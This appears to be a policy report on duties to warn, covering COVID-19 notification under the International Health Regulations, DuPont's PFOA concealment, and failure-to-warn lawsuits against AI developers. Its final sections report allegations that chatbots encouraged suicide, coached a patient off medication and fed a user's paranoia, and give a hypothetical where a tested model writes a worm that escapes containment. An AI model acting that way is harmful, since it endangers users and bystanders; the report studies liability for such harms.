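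On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, and the notices leaked online. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from three sources, none of which was a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask about news reports. ProMED, an American website that tracks outbreaks, posted a machine translation of one report. WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from the city.

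If the 48 hours for assessment began with the urgent notices, China had to notify WHO by 2 January. According to its official timeline, China began informing WHO regularly on 3 January, which would be about a day late. The 48 hours may have begun earlier, since the news organisation Caixin reported that a commercial laboratory had sequenced the virus by 26 December. However, hospitals received such results before national officials did.

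It is also unclear whether China answered WHO's questions in time. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said that WHO formally requested verification on 1 January, which would put China's briefing on 3 January outside the 24-hour limit. The panel describes the 1 January message as a request for information and dates the formal verification request to 3 January, which would mean China replied the same day.

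### The delays after the first notice

The later delays were longer and probably did more harm. The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced almost the whole genome on 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a team led by Yong-zhen Zhang of Fudan University posted one on an open website. Signs that the virus was spreading between people had appeared by the end of December, but Chinese experts did not confirm this publicly until 20 January, a week after Thailand had found the first case outside China. People could leave Wuhan with few restrictions until 23 January.

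After the first notice, a government must keep sending WHO "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, but no deadline applies to these updates. Officials also need doctors to tell them what is happening. On the day China briefed WHO, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist who had shared the SARS result with former classmates. The reprimand gave doctors who saw it a reason not to share later warnings.

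The panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), found that information about cases came too slowly and that some reporting requirements were "too vague". It concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. Clark acknowledged that detection may have been fast compared with earlier outbreaks, but said in UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) that viruses move in minutes and hours.

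The panel also criticised WHO's own warnings. In the first weeks WHO told governments that transmission between people was possible but that definitive evidence was lacking. The panel thought WHO could have advised them to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people unless the evidence showed otherwise. Such advice resembles the rebuttable presumption that Sachs defends in his version of the precautionary principle. Both messages would have been honest about the evidence, but a health minister would have known how to act on the second.

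WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when 98 cases had appeared in 18 countries outside China. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It called February a lost month. Even after the declaration, most governments did little until March, because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while they were unsure how bad the disease would be.

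A punctual notice on 2 January would therefore probably not have prevented the pandemic by itself, because most of the governments receiving it were the same ones that did little after the declaration. But a few countries acted early and did much better than those that waited, so the lost days mattered to governments prepared to use them. The panel warns that its judgements benefit from hindsight.

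### An accident, or an event that may become an emergency

The nuclear convention covers releases that have not yet happened, but only once an accident has begun. In 1983, during tests at Ignalina in Lithuania, Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods of a reactor like Chernobyl's could briefly raise its power. This flaw contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later. The convention would not have required the Soviet government to tell other countries about the flaw, because no accident had occurred. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety now requires governments to report periodically on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants and answer one another's questions, but it does not set deadlines in hours.

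The health regulations apply earlier. They define an event as a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so the theft of a dangerous virus from a laboratory might qualify before anyone fell ill. A plan to build mirror bacteria probably would not, because nothing has occurred yet. Neither treaty helps much when the only evidence of danger is a mechanism or a worrying test result. Anyone drafting a similar treaty for AI would have to decide whether that kind of evidence should be enough to require a warning.

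The time limits also differ in where they start. "Forthwith" is vague, but it runs from the accident, which is hard for the plant's operators to miss. The 24-hour limit starts only when the assessment ends, so a government can gain time by assessing slowly. A compilation by WHO (2023) records that India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States proposed to prevent this by amending Article 6 to require that the assessment be finished within 48 hours of the national contact point receiving the information. Governments left the proposal out of the amendments they adopted in 2024.

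### The price of reporting

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to report it to other countries. Governments have learned that reporting can be expensive. When plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, other countries suspended flights and restricted Indian goods. Fewer than 100 people died, but India lost an estimated two billion dollars.

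South Africa had a similar experience in November 2021. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government told WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, so the variant was already in Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants.

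The health regulations are supposed to prevent needless restrictions of this kind, but governments often ignore them in a crisis. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites a count of 174 countries and territories with travel restrictions by 23 March 2020. Some scholars consider indiscriminate border closures a breach of the regulations, while others think they were a necessary precaution. The closures may have been justified if they slowed the virus, but governments still learned from them that they can lose trade by reporting an outbreak honestly.

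For example, a government that reports an outbreak might lose 100 in trade and tourism but stop the disease. If it says nothing, there is a probability *p* that the outbreak grows and it loses the same 100, plus another 300 from illness at home. Silence costs 400*p* on average, so reporting is cheaper only when *p* is above 25%. The government's calculation leaves out harm to other countries, which may be far larger.

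Compensation and outside detection would each lower that threshold. If other countries compensated the reporting country for half its lost trade, reporting would cost 50 and the threshold would fall to 12.5%. If instead there were an 80% chance that a website or a foreign laboratory would expose even an outbreak that dies out, silence would cost 400*p* + 80(1 − *p*), and the threshold would fall to about 6%. WHO's power to use unofficial reports is therefore valuable even when it uncovers nothing, because a government that expects exposure has less to gain from hiding an outbreak.

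### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

Amendments to the health regulations took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. They keep the two-out-of-four rule and the 24-hour limits. Annex 2 now also lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which officials must put through the four questions. The outbreak in Wuhan was such a cluster, though the old wording already covered events of unknown cause.

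Two changes from "may" to "should" could matter more. A government that lacks the information to complete the instrument now "should" keep WHO advised. This provision comes closest to covering unquantified risk, but it is still not an obligation. WHO now "should" also share information with other states when a government refuses its help and the danger is serious enough.

The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's director-general can declare one when a communicable disease is at high risk of spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, even if it has not yet done so. WHO must also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines and medicines during an emergency, which gives poorer countries something in return for their reports. A new committee of states oversees implementation but cannot punish states that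 fail to comply.

The United States, one of the countries that had asked for the 48-hour limit, rejected the amendments in July 2025, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. Italy also rejected the amendments. A state that rejects them remains under the earlier text, which has the same 24-hour limits. Four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments had until March 2026 to decide, and the new text applied from 19 September 2026 to any of them that did not object.

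WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran and Italy. The United States did not take part. The duty to report outbreaks remains in the International Health Regulations, while the agreement deals mainly with preparation and the sharing of vaccines, treatments and pathogens.

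The agreement's terms on sharing pathogens address another reason countries withhold information. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until an annex settles the details.

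Negotiators missed their target of finishing the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026 and again failed to agree in July. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries then could not know who had used their data and would have no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September governments were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, but he says delegates from both sides described the talks as calm. After another round in November, WHO's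 *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

### The six questions

| Question | Nuclear accident convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where the event occurs; other states that find exported cases or contaminated goods |
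| To whom? | The IAEA and states that are or may be affected | WHO, which informs other states |
| On what evidence? | An accident with an actual or likely release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | An event that may become an international emergency, normally shown by two positive answers out of four |
| What, and by when? | The nature, time and place "forthwith"; available details promptly, with updates | Available public health information within 24 hours of assessment, then continuing reports with no fixed deadline |
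| What may the holder withhold? | Weapons accidents; it may give other details in confidence | No general exception for secrets; WHO at first keeps most of the information confidential among governments |
| What follows a breach? | No sanction; arbitration or a court case unless the state has opted out | No sanction; WHO may tell other states what it has learned elsewhere |

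## DuPont's PFOA studies and the duty to tell the regulator

Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease oblige governments to give warning, but nobody can fine a government that stays silent. A national legislature can place a similar duty on companies and punish those that breach it. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has imposed such a duty on chemical companies since 1977. In the best-known case under that section, DuPont went almost twenty years without telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what it had learned about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon.

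### What section 8(e) requires

Under section 8(e), any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA at once when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to people or nature, unless it knows that EPA already has it. The section does not require the company to tell the people exposed, who have to rely on EPA to publish the notice or act on it.

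EPA explains how it interprets these words in guidance that it first issued in 1978 and republished with changes in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal. EPA notes in its answers to common questions that the guidance, unlike the statute, does not bind companies.

EPA judges whether a risk is substantial by how serious the effect is and by the "fact or probability" that it will occur, without considering the chemical's economic benefits. For cancer, birth defects or death, the duty to report requires almost no evidence of exposure, because the chemical's presence on the market is enough. For contaminated soil or water, the duty also requires signs that people or wildlife have had significant exposure, or probably will. A company therefore needs to know less about the likelihood of a more serious effect before it must report it, which makes the rule well suited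 to unquantified risks.

A company should report before it has proof. Its evidence must reliably connect the effect to the chemical, but need not establish how large the risk is. One controlled animal experiment can be enough, sometimes before it is complete, but a company may look for corroboration before it reports a test on cells. Several weak signals can also require a report when taken together. In EPA's example, exposed workers feel dizzy, and early experiments with the same chemical show nervous system damage. The dizziness alone might not be serious enough to report, but it is when combined with the experimental results.

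A company has information as soon as any employee able to appreciate its significance has it, so directors can't use the excuse that nobody told them. EPA also treats the company as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position could be expected to know. Employees must report the information themselves unless their company has a procedure for passing it to management. Under that procedure, the company must tell them in writing whether it reported their finding and, if it did not, that they have a right to report it to EPA themselves.

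The company has 30 calendar days to report. Before 2003, the guidance allowed 15 working days. In an emergency, such as a dangerous spill, the company should report by phone immediately. EPA estimated that a first notice takes 27 hours to prepare on average, which is a minor burden. Companies can keep details of their manufacturing processes confidential, but not the health findings, and usually not the name of the chemical.

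### What DuPont knew, and when

DuPont began using PFOA, which it called C8, in 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The human body takes more than four years to clear half of the PFOA in it, according to EPA's settlement file (2013). Based on the dates and titles of DuPont's internal papers in the exhibit list from the case (EPA, 2016), in September 1978 company staff reviewed the medical records of workers with long exposure, and in 1979 they wrote a series of memos about fluorine compounds in workers' blood.

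A study by 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, suggested that the chemical might damage the eyes of unborn rats. In March 1981, 3M sent EPA a section 8(e) letter about the family of chemicals that includes PFOA, and told DuPont's laboratory a week later. DuPont drew up a study of pregnancies among its own workers and tested women's blood. It found PFOA in pregnant workers and learned that at least one had passed it to her fetus. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical’s Danger* reports that two of five babies born to exposed employees had similar rare birth defects. DuPont moved women out of the areas where it used PFOA and told them to consult a doctor before becoming pregnant.

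The exhibits include a letter that DuPont's laboratory sent EPA in March 1982 about PFOA crossing the placenta in rats. DuPont had evidence at the time that PFOA also crossed the placenta in people, but it did not give EPA those results.

Two cases of birth defects among five babies could have been a coincidence, and EPA's charge did not depend on them. The agency considered the chemical's passage to a human fetus significant in itself, because it previously had only animal data. DuPont's decision to move the women is good evidence that the company took the danger seriously. A law could require companies to tell the regulator about a risk when they take such a step, since outsiders can verify it, but this would give employers a reason to delay protecting their staff.

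DuPont also tested local drinking water from 1984 and found PFOA in it. In June 1991 it set a guideline of 1 part per billion (ppb) for community water, though it later said the figure was provisional until February 1992. EPA's lawyers alleged that on 23 June the company found PFOA in a new well at Lubeck, 2.7 miles from the plant. They said its staff began reviewing their water data three days later to decide whether to report. One sample had contained 3.9 ppb, but the staff decided that no notice was necessary. Samples taken in November again exceeded the guideline.

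In May 1997 EPA asked DuPont, under the plant's waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later and left out the human data from 1981. This omission is harder to excuse than the company's earlier failure to report them, because DuPont no longer had to guess whether EPA would want the information.

### How the agency found out

On 6 March 2001 Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of people living near the plant, sent EPA documents that he had been able to demand from the company because of the lawsuit. Without the lawsuit, EPA might have waited much longer to see them.

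In July 2004, EPA (2004) announced a complaint alleging that DuPont had failed to report information between June 1981 and March 2001. Within a month, DuPont received blood results for twelve people living near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 ppb, compared with about 5 ppb in the general population. DuPont also missed the 30-day deadline for reporting these results, and Bilott gave them to EPA in September. EPA added a fourth count for these results and a fifth for results from ten more residents. DuPont then handed over 41 boxes of papers, in which EPA found three unreported rat studies from 1997.

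DuPont's *TSCA Section 8(e) PFOA Reporting Requirements* (2003), a letter to EPA, called allegations about the company's 1981 blood data unwarranted. DuPont later argued that the human data did not prove a substantial risk and merely confirmed similar animal results it had already submitted. This defence is weak because Section 8(e) does not require proof, and the first human result removes the doubt about whether people react as rats do. EPA's 2003 guidance excuses confirmatory results only if they substantially duplicate a well-established effect in respects such as dose and species.

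### The price of silence

DuPont settled all eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e), in December 2005. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million civil penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the company admitted no guilt or liability. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case under any environmental statute.

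It was still a small fraction of the maximum possible penalty. For the 1981 data alone, 7,204 days of not reporting at up to $27,500 a day came to $183.8 million. EPA's lawyers feared that a judge would reduce this sum on either or both of two grounds. EPA's policy divided the penalty by 30 unless DuPont's failure to report had directly disrupted the agency's work on serious risks. DuPont could also invoke a five-year time limit.

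| Possible ruling on the 1981 data | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Full daily rate for the whole period | $183.8 million |
| Full daily rate for the last five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| Reduced rate for the whole period | $6.1 million |
| Reduced rate for the last five years | $0.55 million |
| The whole claim is too old | Nothing |

EPA's caution is understandable, because no judge had ever imposed the full daily rate under section 8(e). The agency also reported that companies sent it significantly more risk information after it filed the complaint. But the time limit rewards concealment, because the longer a company hides a finding from the regulator, the more of the violation may become too old to punish.

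The penalty was about $1,400 for each day that DuPont withheld the 1981 data. *EPA Finds DuPont Guilty Withholding Teflon Blood and Water Pollution Studies*, by the advocacy group EWG, argues that DuPont's silence protected profits of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for decades. Nobody can know what EPA would have done with the data in 1981. In its complaint, EPA said only that its later assessment of PFOA "might have been more expeditious".

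### Thirty years from signal to estimate

EPA's case left open whether PFOA had made anyone ill, and the residents' class action did more to answer that question. Under a settlement approved in 2005, the two sides chose three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, to form the C8 Science Panel. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link", meaning that a connection with PFOA among the residents was more likely than not. If it found one, DuPont could not dispute in the residents' lawsuits that PFOA could cause the disease. If it found none, the residents gave up their right to sue over that disease. Both sides accepted these terms before anyone knew the results, so they had little to gain from attacking the science later.

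About 69,000 people answered questions about their health in 2005 and 2006, and nearly all gave blood. Their median PFOA level was about 28 ppb. The panel estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions, the movement of air and water, and where the person had lived. It then compared disease rates at different exposure levels. In 2011 and 2012 it reported probable links with kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with dozens of other conditions, including birth defects.

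Even these findings had wide margins of error. In a 2013 study of about 32,000 adults, Steenland and two colleagues found that each 2.7-fold rise in estimated exposure was associated with a 34% higher rate of testicular cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from no increase to a 79% increase. The same rise in exposure was associated with a 10% higher rate of kidney cancer, but that interval included a small decrease.

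The panel linked PFOA to cancers that the early pregnancy data could not have revealed, but its findings did not support the fear of birth defects that had alarmed DuPont in 1981. The 1981 results were still important, because an early report can start the right research even if its first hypothesis is wrong, and here that research began more than twenty years late.

Official limits on PFOA fell as the evidence improved. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that in 2002 DuPont had to supply clean water only to homes where PFOA exceeded 150 ppb, a level set by a team formed under a state order. This threshold fell to 0.5 ppb in 2006 and 0.07 ppb in 2017, and in 2024 EPA set a national limit of 0.004 ppb. The 3.9 ppb sample that DuPont chose not to report was far below the 2002 threshold but almost eight times the 2006 one. A duty that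 begins only when a company exceeds an official limit would miss dangers that regulators do not yet know how to measure.

About 3,550 residents with diseases on the panel's list sued. After losing three trials, DuPont settled the claims in 2017 together with Chemours, which had taken over the plant. The settlement was for $671 million, about 40 times the value of the EPA settlement. The residents were compensated for illness, whereas EPA was punishing DuPont for withholding information. Even so, a company comparing the two amounts would fear evidence of harm much more than the penalty for hiding it.

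### The reward for not knowing

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law makes this fear a reason not to test. People who sue over an illness usually have to prove that the product can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, but an unfavourable result would help the people suing it, and without research they have little evidence to show a court. Section 8(e) adds to the problem because companies must report what they find but need not test. EPA's power to treat a company as knowing what a prudent person would have known doesn't extend to the results of tests that were never run.

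Suppose a chemical has a 10% chance of causing serious disease. A study that would settle the question costs 2, and the company that makes it loses 100 if the chemical is shown to be harmful. If the company runs the study, it expects to lose 12. If it does not, and injured people can prove their case only one time in five, it expects to lose 2.

Wagner proposed easing the victims' burden of proof when a manufacturer had not done basic safety testing, so that the company would have to show its product was not to blame. If a company that skipped testing then had to pay whenever its chemical was harmful, not testing would cost it 10, still less than the 12 for testing. But without a study, it would also struggle to defend a harmless chemical. If it lost 100 in more than about one in 45 of those cases, testing would be cheaper. Makers of harmless products can avoid this risk by testing, though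 the rule may seem unfair to them. These figures also leave out what a company saves by discovering a danger early and changing its product.

DuPont's conduct fits only part of Wagner's argument. The company measured PFOA in blood and water for years but kept the results from EPA. Since DuPont was already testing, a duty to test would have changed little without an effective penalty for withholding results. But its measurements also became evidence against it, and a competitor following the case could have concluded that it should either report results promptly or never sample anyone's blood.

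### Making companies look

The most direct remedy is to require tests before a company may sell a product. American pesticide law does this, and since 2007 the European Union's REACH regulation has required safety data for most chemicals that a company makes or imports at a rate of at least a tonne a year. The original Toxic Substances Control Act was much weaker. To require tests, EPA had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it, and then write a regulation.

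Arranging tests could take years even for a familiar substance. In June 1996, EPA set out its case for testing ethylene dichloride, an ingredient in PVC plastic. According to the Federal Register, it did not sign the final testing agreement until May 2003. In 2016, Congress gave EPA the power to order tests without writing a regulation.

Another remedy is to make it cheaper for companies to admit what they already know. In February 1991 EPA invited companies to search their files for results that they should have reported under section 8(e). Those that joined its Compliance Audit Program paid a set penalty for each late report, up to $1 million per company. If each report cost $10,000, for example, a company would reach that limit with its hundredth report and pay nothing for the rest. Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. Many may have concerned minor hazards, since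 a company near the limit had good reason to include doubtful cases. Still, the number shows how poorly section 8(e) had worked during its first 14 years.

DuPont joined the programme in July 1991 and settled its violations under it in 1996, but EPA did not receive the 1981 human data until Bilott sent them. Such an audit depends on the company's own judgement about what it should have reported.

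The amnesty also weakened EPA's case over the drinking water. In June 1991, three days before DuPont found PFOA in the Lubeck well, EPA suspended part of its guidance on environmental contamination, though it reminded companies that the statute still applied. EPA planned a second phase of the audit for contamination data but abandoned it in 1996. It then promised not to seek penalties over contamination data that predated its revised guidance, which did not appear until 2003. DuPont argued that the promise covered everything it had found in the water up to then. EPA replied that the promise did not cover the years from 1991 to 1996. The judge wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. An amnesty should therefore cover only information that a company already holds on a fixed date, or it may also excuse the company for withholding what it learns later.

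### What depends on the danger being a chemical

EPA has toxicologists who can interpret a rat study, and laboratories follow agreed methods, so others can evaluate one company's result. PFOA stays in the blood for years and reached people mainly through water that investigators could sample, which let the Science Panel compare residents with different levels of exposure. An engineer who sees a new AI system behave strangely in a test has no comparable dose to measure or group of exposed people to study, and may not know which regulator to call.

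The harm from PFOA was also slow and uneven enough that learning about it late still helped. In 2012, residents could still filter their water and have doctors check them for cancer. A study of tens of thousands of people exposed to mirror bacteria would come after the catastrophe that a warning is meant to prevent.

Other parts of section 8(e) would work without a known dose or exposure route. A law on another technology could treat what a company's engineers know as the company's knowledge, protect employees who go to the regulator, and require less evidence of likelihood when the possible harm is greater. It would still need an example like EPA's one of the dizzy workers, to show companies which combinations of weak signals they have to report.

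### The six questions

| Question | Section 8(e) | The DuPont case |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | Companies that make, process or distribute chemicals, and their employees unless the company has a reporting procedure | DuPont |
| To whom? | EPA, which can make most of it public | EPA, which learned of the 1981 data from a lawyer suing the company |
| On what evidence? | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk, without proof or a firm probability | PFOA passing from a worker to her fetus; drinking water above DuPont's own guideline |
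| What, and by when? | The effect, the source and the supporting data within 30 days; emergencies at once | The 1981 data reached EPA almost 20 years late |
| What may the holder withhold? | Manufacturing details, but not health findings | DuPont claimed confidentiality for the identities of three other chemicals |
| What follows a breach? | Daily fines and possible criminal prosecution | A $16.5 million settlement without admission of liability |

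## Lawsuits over failure to warn, and how they would apply to catastrophic AI harm

Section 8(e) required DuPont to inform a regulator. American liability law also gives companies a duty to warn the people their products may injure, and lets those people sue for damages if they received no adequate warning. People have begun to sue AI companies for breaching this duty, but so far only over individual deaths and injuries.

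### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant generally has to prove that the maker owed a duty to warn, that it knew or could have known of the danger, that its warning was missing or inadequate, that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, and that the claimant suffered damage. A federal appeals court applied these rules to asbestos in *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation in Texas since 1936. He sued several manufacturers in 1969 and died of his illness before the trial.

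The manufacturers argued that nobody had understood the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, which means keeping up with scientific discoveries and testing its own products. Studies of lung disease from asbestos went back decades, yet no manufacturer had tested what its insulation did to the people who installed it. From 1964 some packages carried a caution that inhaling too much asbestos over a long period might be harmful. The court found that this gave workers no idea that the disease could kill them.

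The duty to warn can continue after a sale. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law, a 1998 summary that courts may choose to follow, the test is whether a reasonable seller would have sent a warning. A reasonable seller would do so if four conditions are met: it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. An AI company can reach its customers more easily than an insulation maker could, because it can put a notice on their screens.

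### "Knowable" when experts disagree

A danger can be knowable even if nobody knows how likely it is. In another asbestos case, in 1991, California's highest court held that makers had to warn only of dangers they could have known about from the generally recognised and prevailing best science of the time. It added that a maker whose own tests contradicted other scientists' findings might escape a negligence claim, which depends on carelessness, but would still lose a strict liability claim, which does not. In an earlier drug case, the court had rejected a duty to pass on every speculative hint of harm, because doctors would then overlook the serious warnings.

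Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from 0.01% to over 20%, but a developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think such warnings and the companies' own statements make it easier to argue that serious misuse was foreseeable. But they add that judges interpret "foreseeable" loosely and sometimes find a harm unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair.

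An opinion survey doesn't assess any particular model. A test in which a model helped a novice plan a pathogen would be much better evidence that its developer knew of a specific danger, and would give the developer something definite to warn about.

Probability matters more to whether a warning was worth its cost. If a warning costs $1 million and would prevent a tenth of the loss from a $1 trillion disaster, it is worth giving when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000. Even an expert estimate of only 0.01% would be ten times that threshold, so the developer could not excuse its silence by pointing to disagreement among experts. This assumes that the developer can warn someone able to prevent a tenth of the loss, and there may be no such person.

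### The first cases against AI companies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her claims included failure to warn. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The company had argued that its chatbot was a service, but the judge treated it as a product for claims about specific design features, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

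Her ruling only allowed the case to continue, and no jury heard it. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle to settle this and several other cases. The court filings included no settlement terms or admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

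The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, claim failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence in their *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In February 2026 a judge grouped their case with others against OpenAI as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The cases were still pending in October, when Bowen Wan's parents joined them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes their allegation that ChatGPT gave their daughter a 25-day plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine.

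Some suits concern victims other than the chatbot's user. In one, a man named Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The Answer San Diego reports in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* that OpenAI failed to stop the suit, which includes a failure-to-warn claim.

Survivors and victims' families have also sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, the company asked the court to dismiss amended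 versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

These cases have settled very little about whether software is a product. One trial judge has treated a chatbot's design features as a product, but her decision doesn't bind other courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts usually seemed not to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Judges have also disagreed about social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, a verdict that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls a landmark. A claimant can win a negligence case without proving that software is a product, however, because negligence law covers careless conduct of any kind.

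Failure-to-warn claims may be easier to prove than design-defect claims. The National Law Review notes that a claimant may struggle to identify a safer design when even developers can't explain why a model produced a particular output. A claimant who alleges failure to warn needs to show only that the company knew enough about the model's behaviour to warn people about it.

### Europe's revised directive

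The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, and therefore AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older rules govern models released before then. Individuals can claim for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and some losses of property and data, without proving carelessness. They must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts consider the product's instructions and warnings when deciding this.

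The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence that only the company holds. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

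A company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the previous directive, holding that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whatever the industry's usual practice. The court's adviser in that case, Giuseppe Tesauro, had argued that even one isolated expert opinion makes a danger foreseeable. On his view, AI developers would find it hard to plead ignorance of a danger that researchers had described in print, however unlikely other experts thought it. They could still argue that nobody could have found the particular fault in their model.

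The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove and let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both texts as recognition that injured people are at a disadvantage in proving what an AI system did. Under the directive that was adopted, a claimant can demand a company's evidence only after suffering damage.

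### Why these rules fit a catastrophe badly

Nobody can claim damages for a disaster that has not happened, and Wagner's fear of the Large Hadron Collider did not give him standing to sue. State officials have somewhat more freedom, because they can challenge misleading safety claims before a catastrophe occurs. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints, which share the same counsel, contain large identical passages. But a company can avoid suits over misleading claims by making fewer promises about safety, without revealing any danger.

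Most victims of a catastrophe would be bystanders who never see a chatbot's warnings, and warning a user who is planning an attack wouldn't protect them. Under a comment in the Restatement, the duty sometimes includes warning other people who could reduce the danger. For a pathogen designed with AI, those might be hospitals and health agencies. Victims' families would then have to prove that the agencies would have acted in time. The developer could reply that most governments did little in February 2020, even after the World Health Organization had declared an emergency.

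AI may also cause harm when there is no user. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a new model prompt it to create a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue the developer for careless containment, because everyone must take reasonable care towards people they foreseeably put at risk. A failure-to-warn claim would fit poorly, since the developer sold the owners nothing and had no way to reach most of them.

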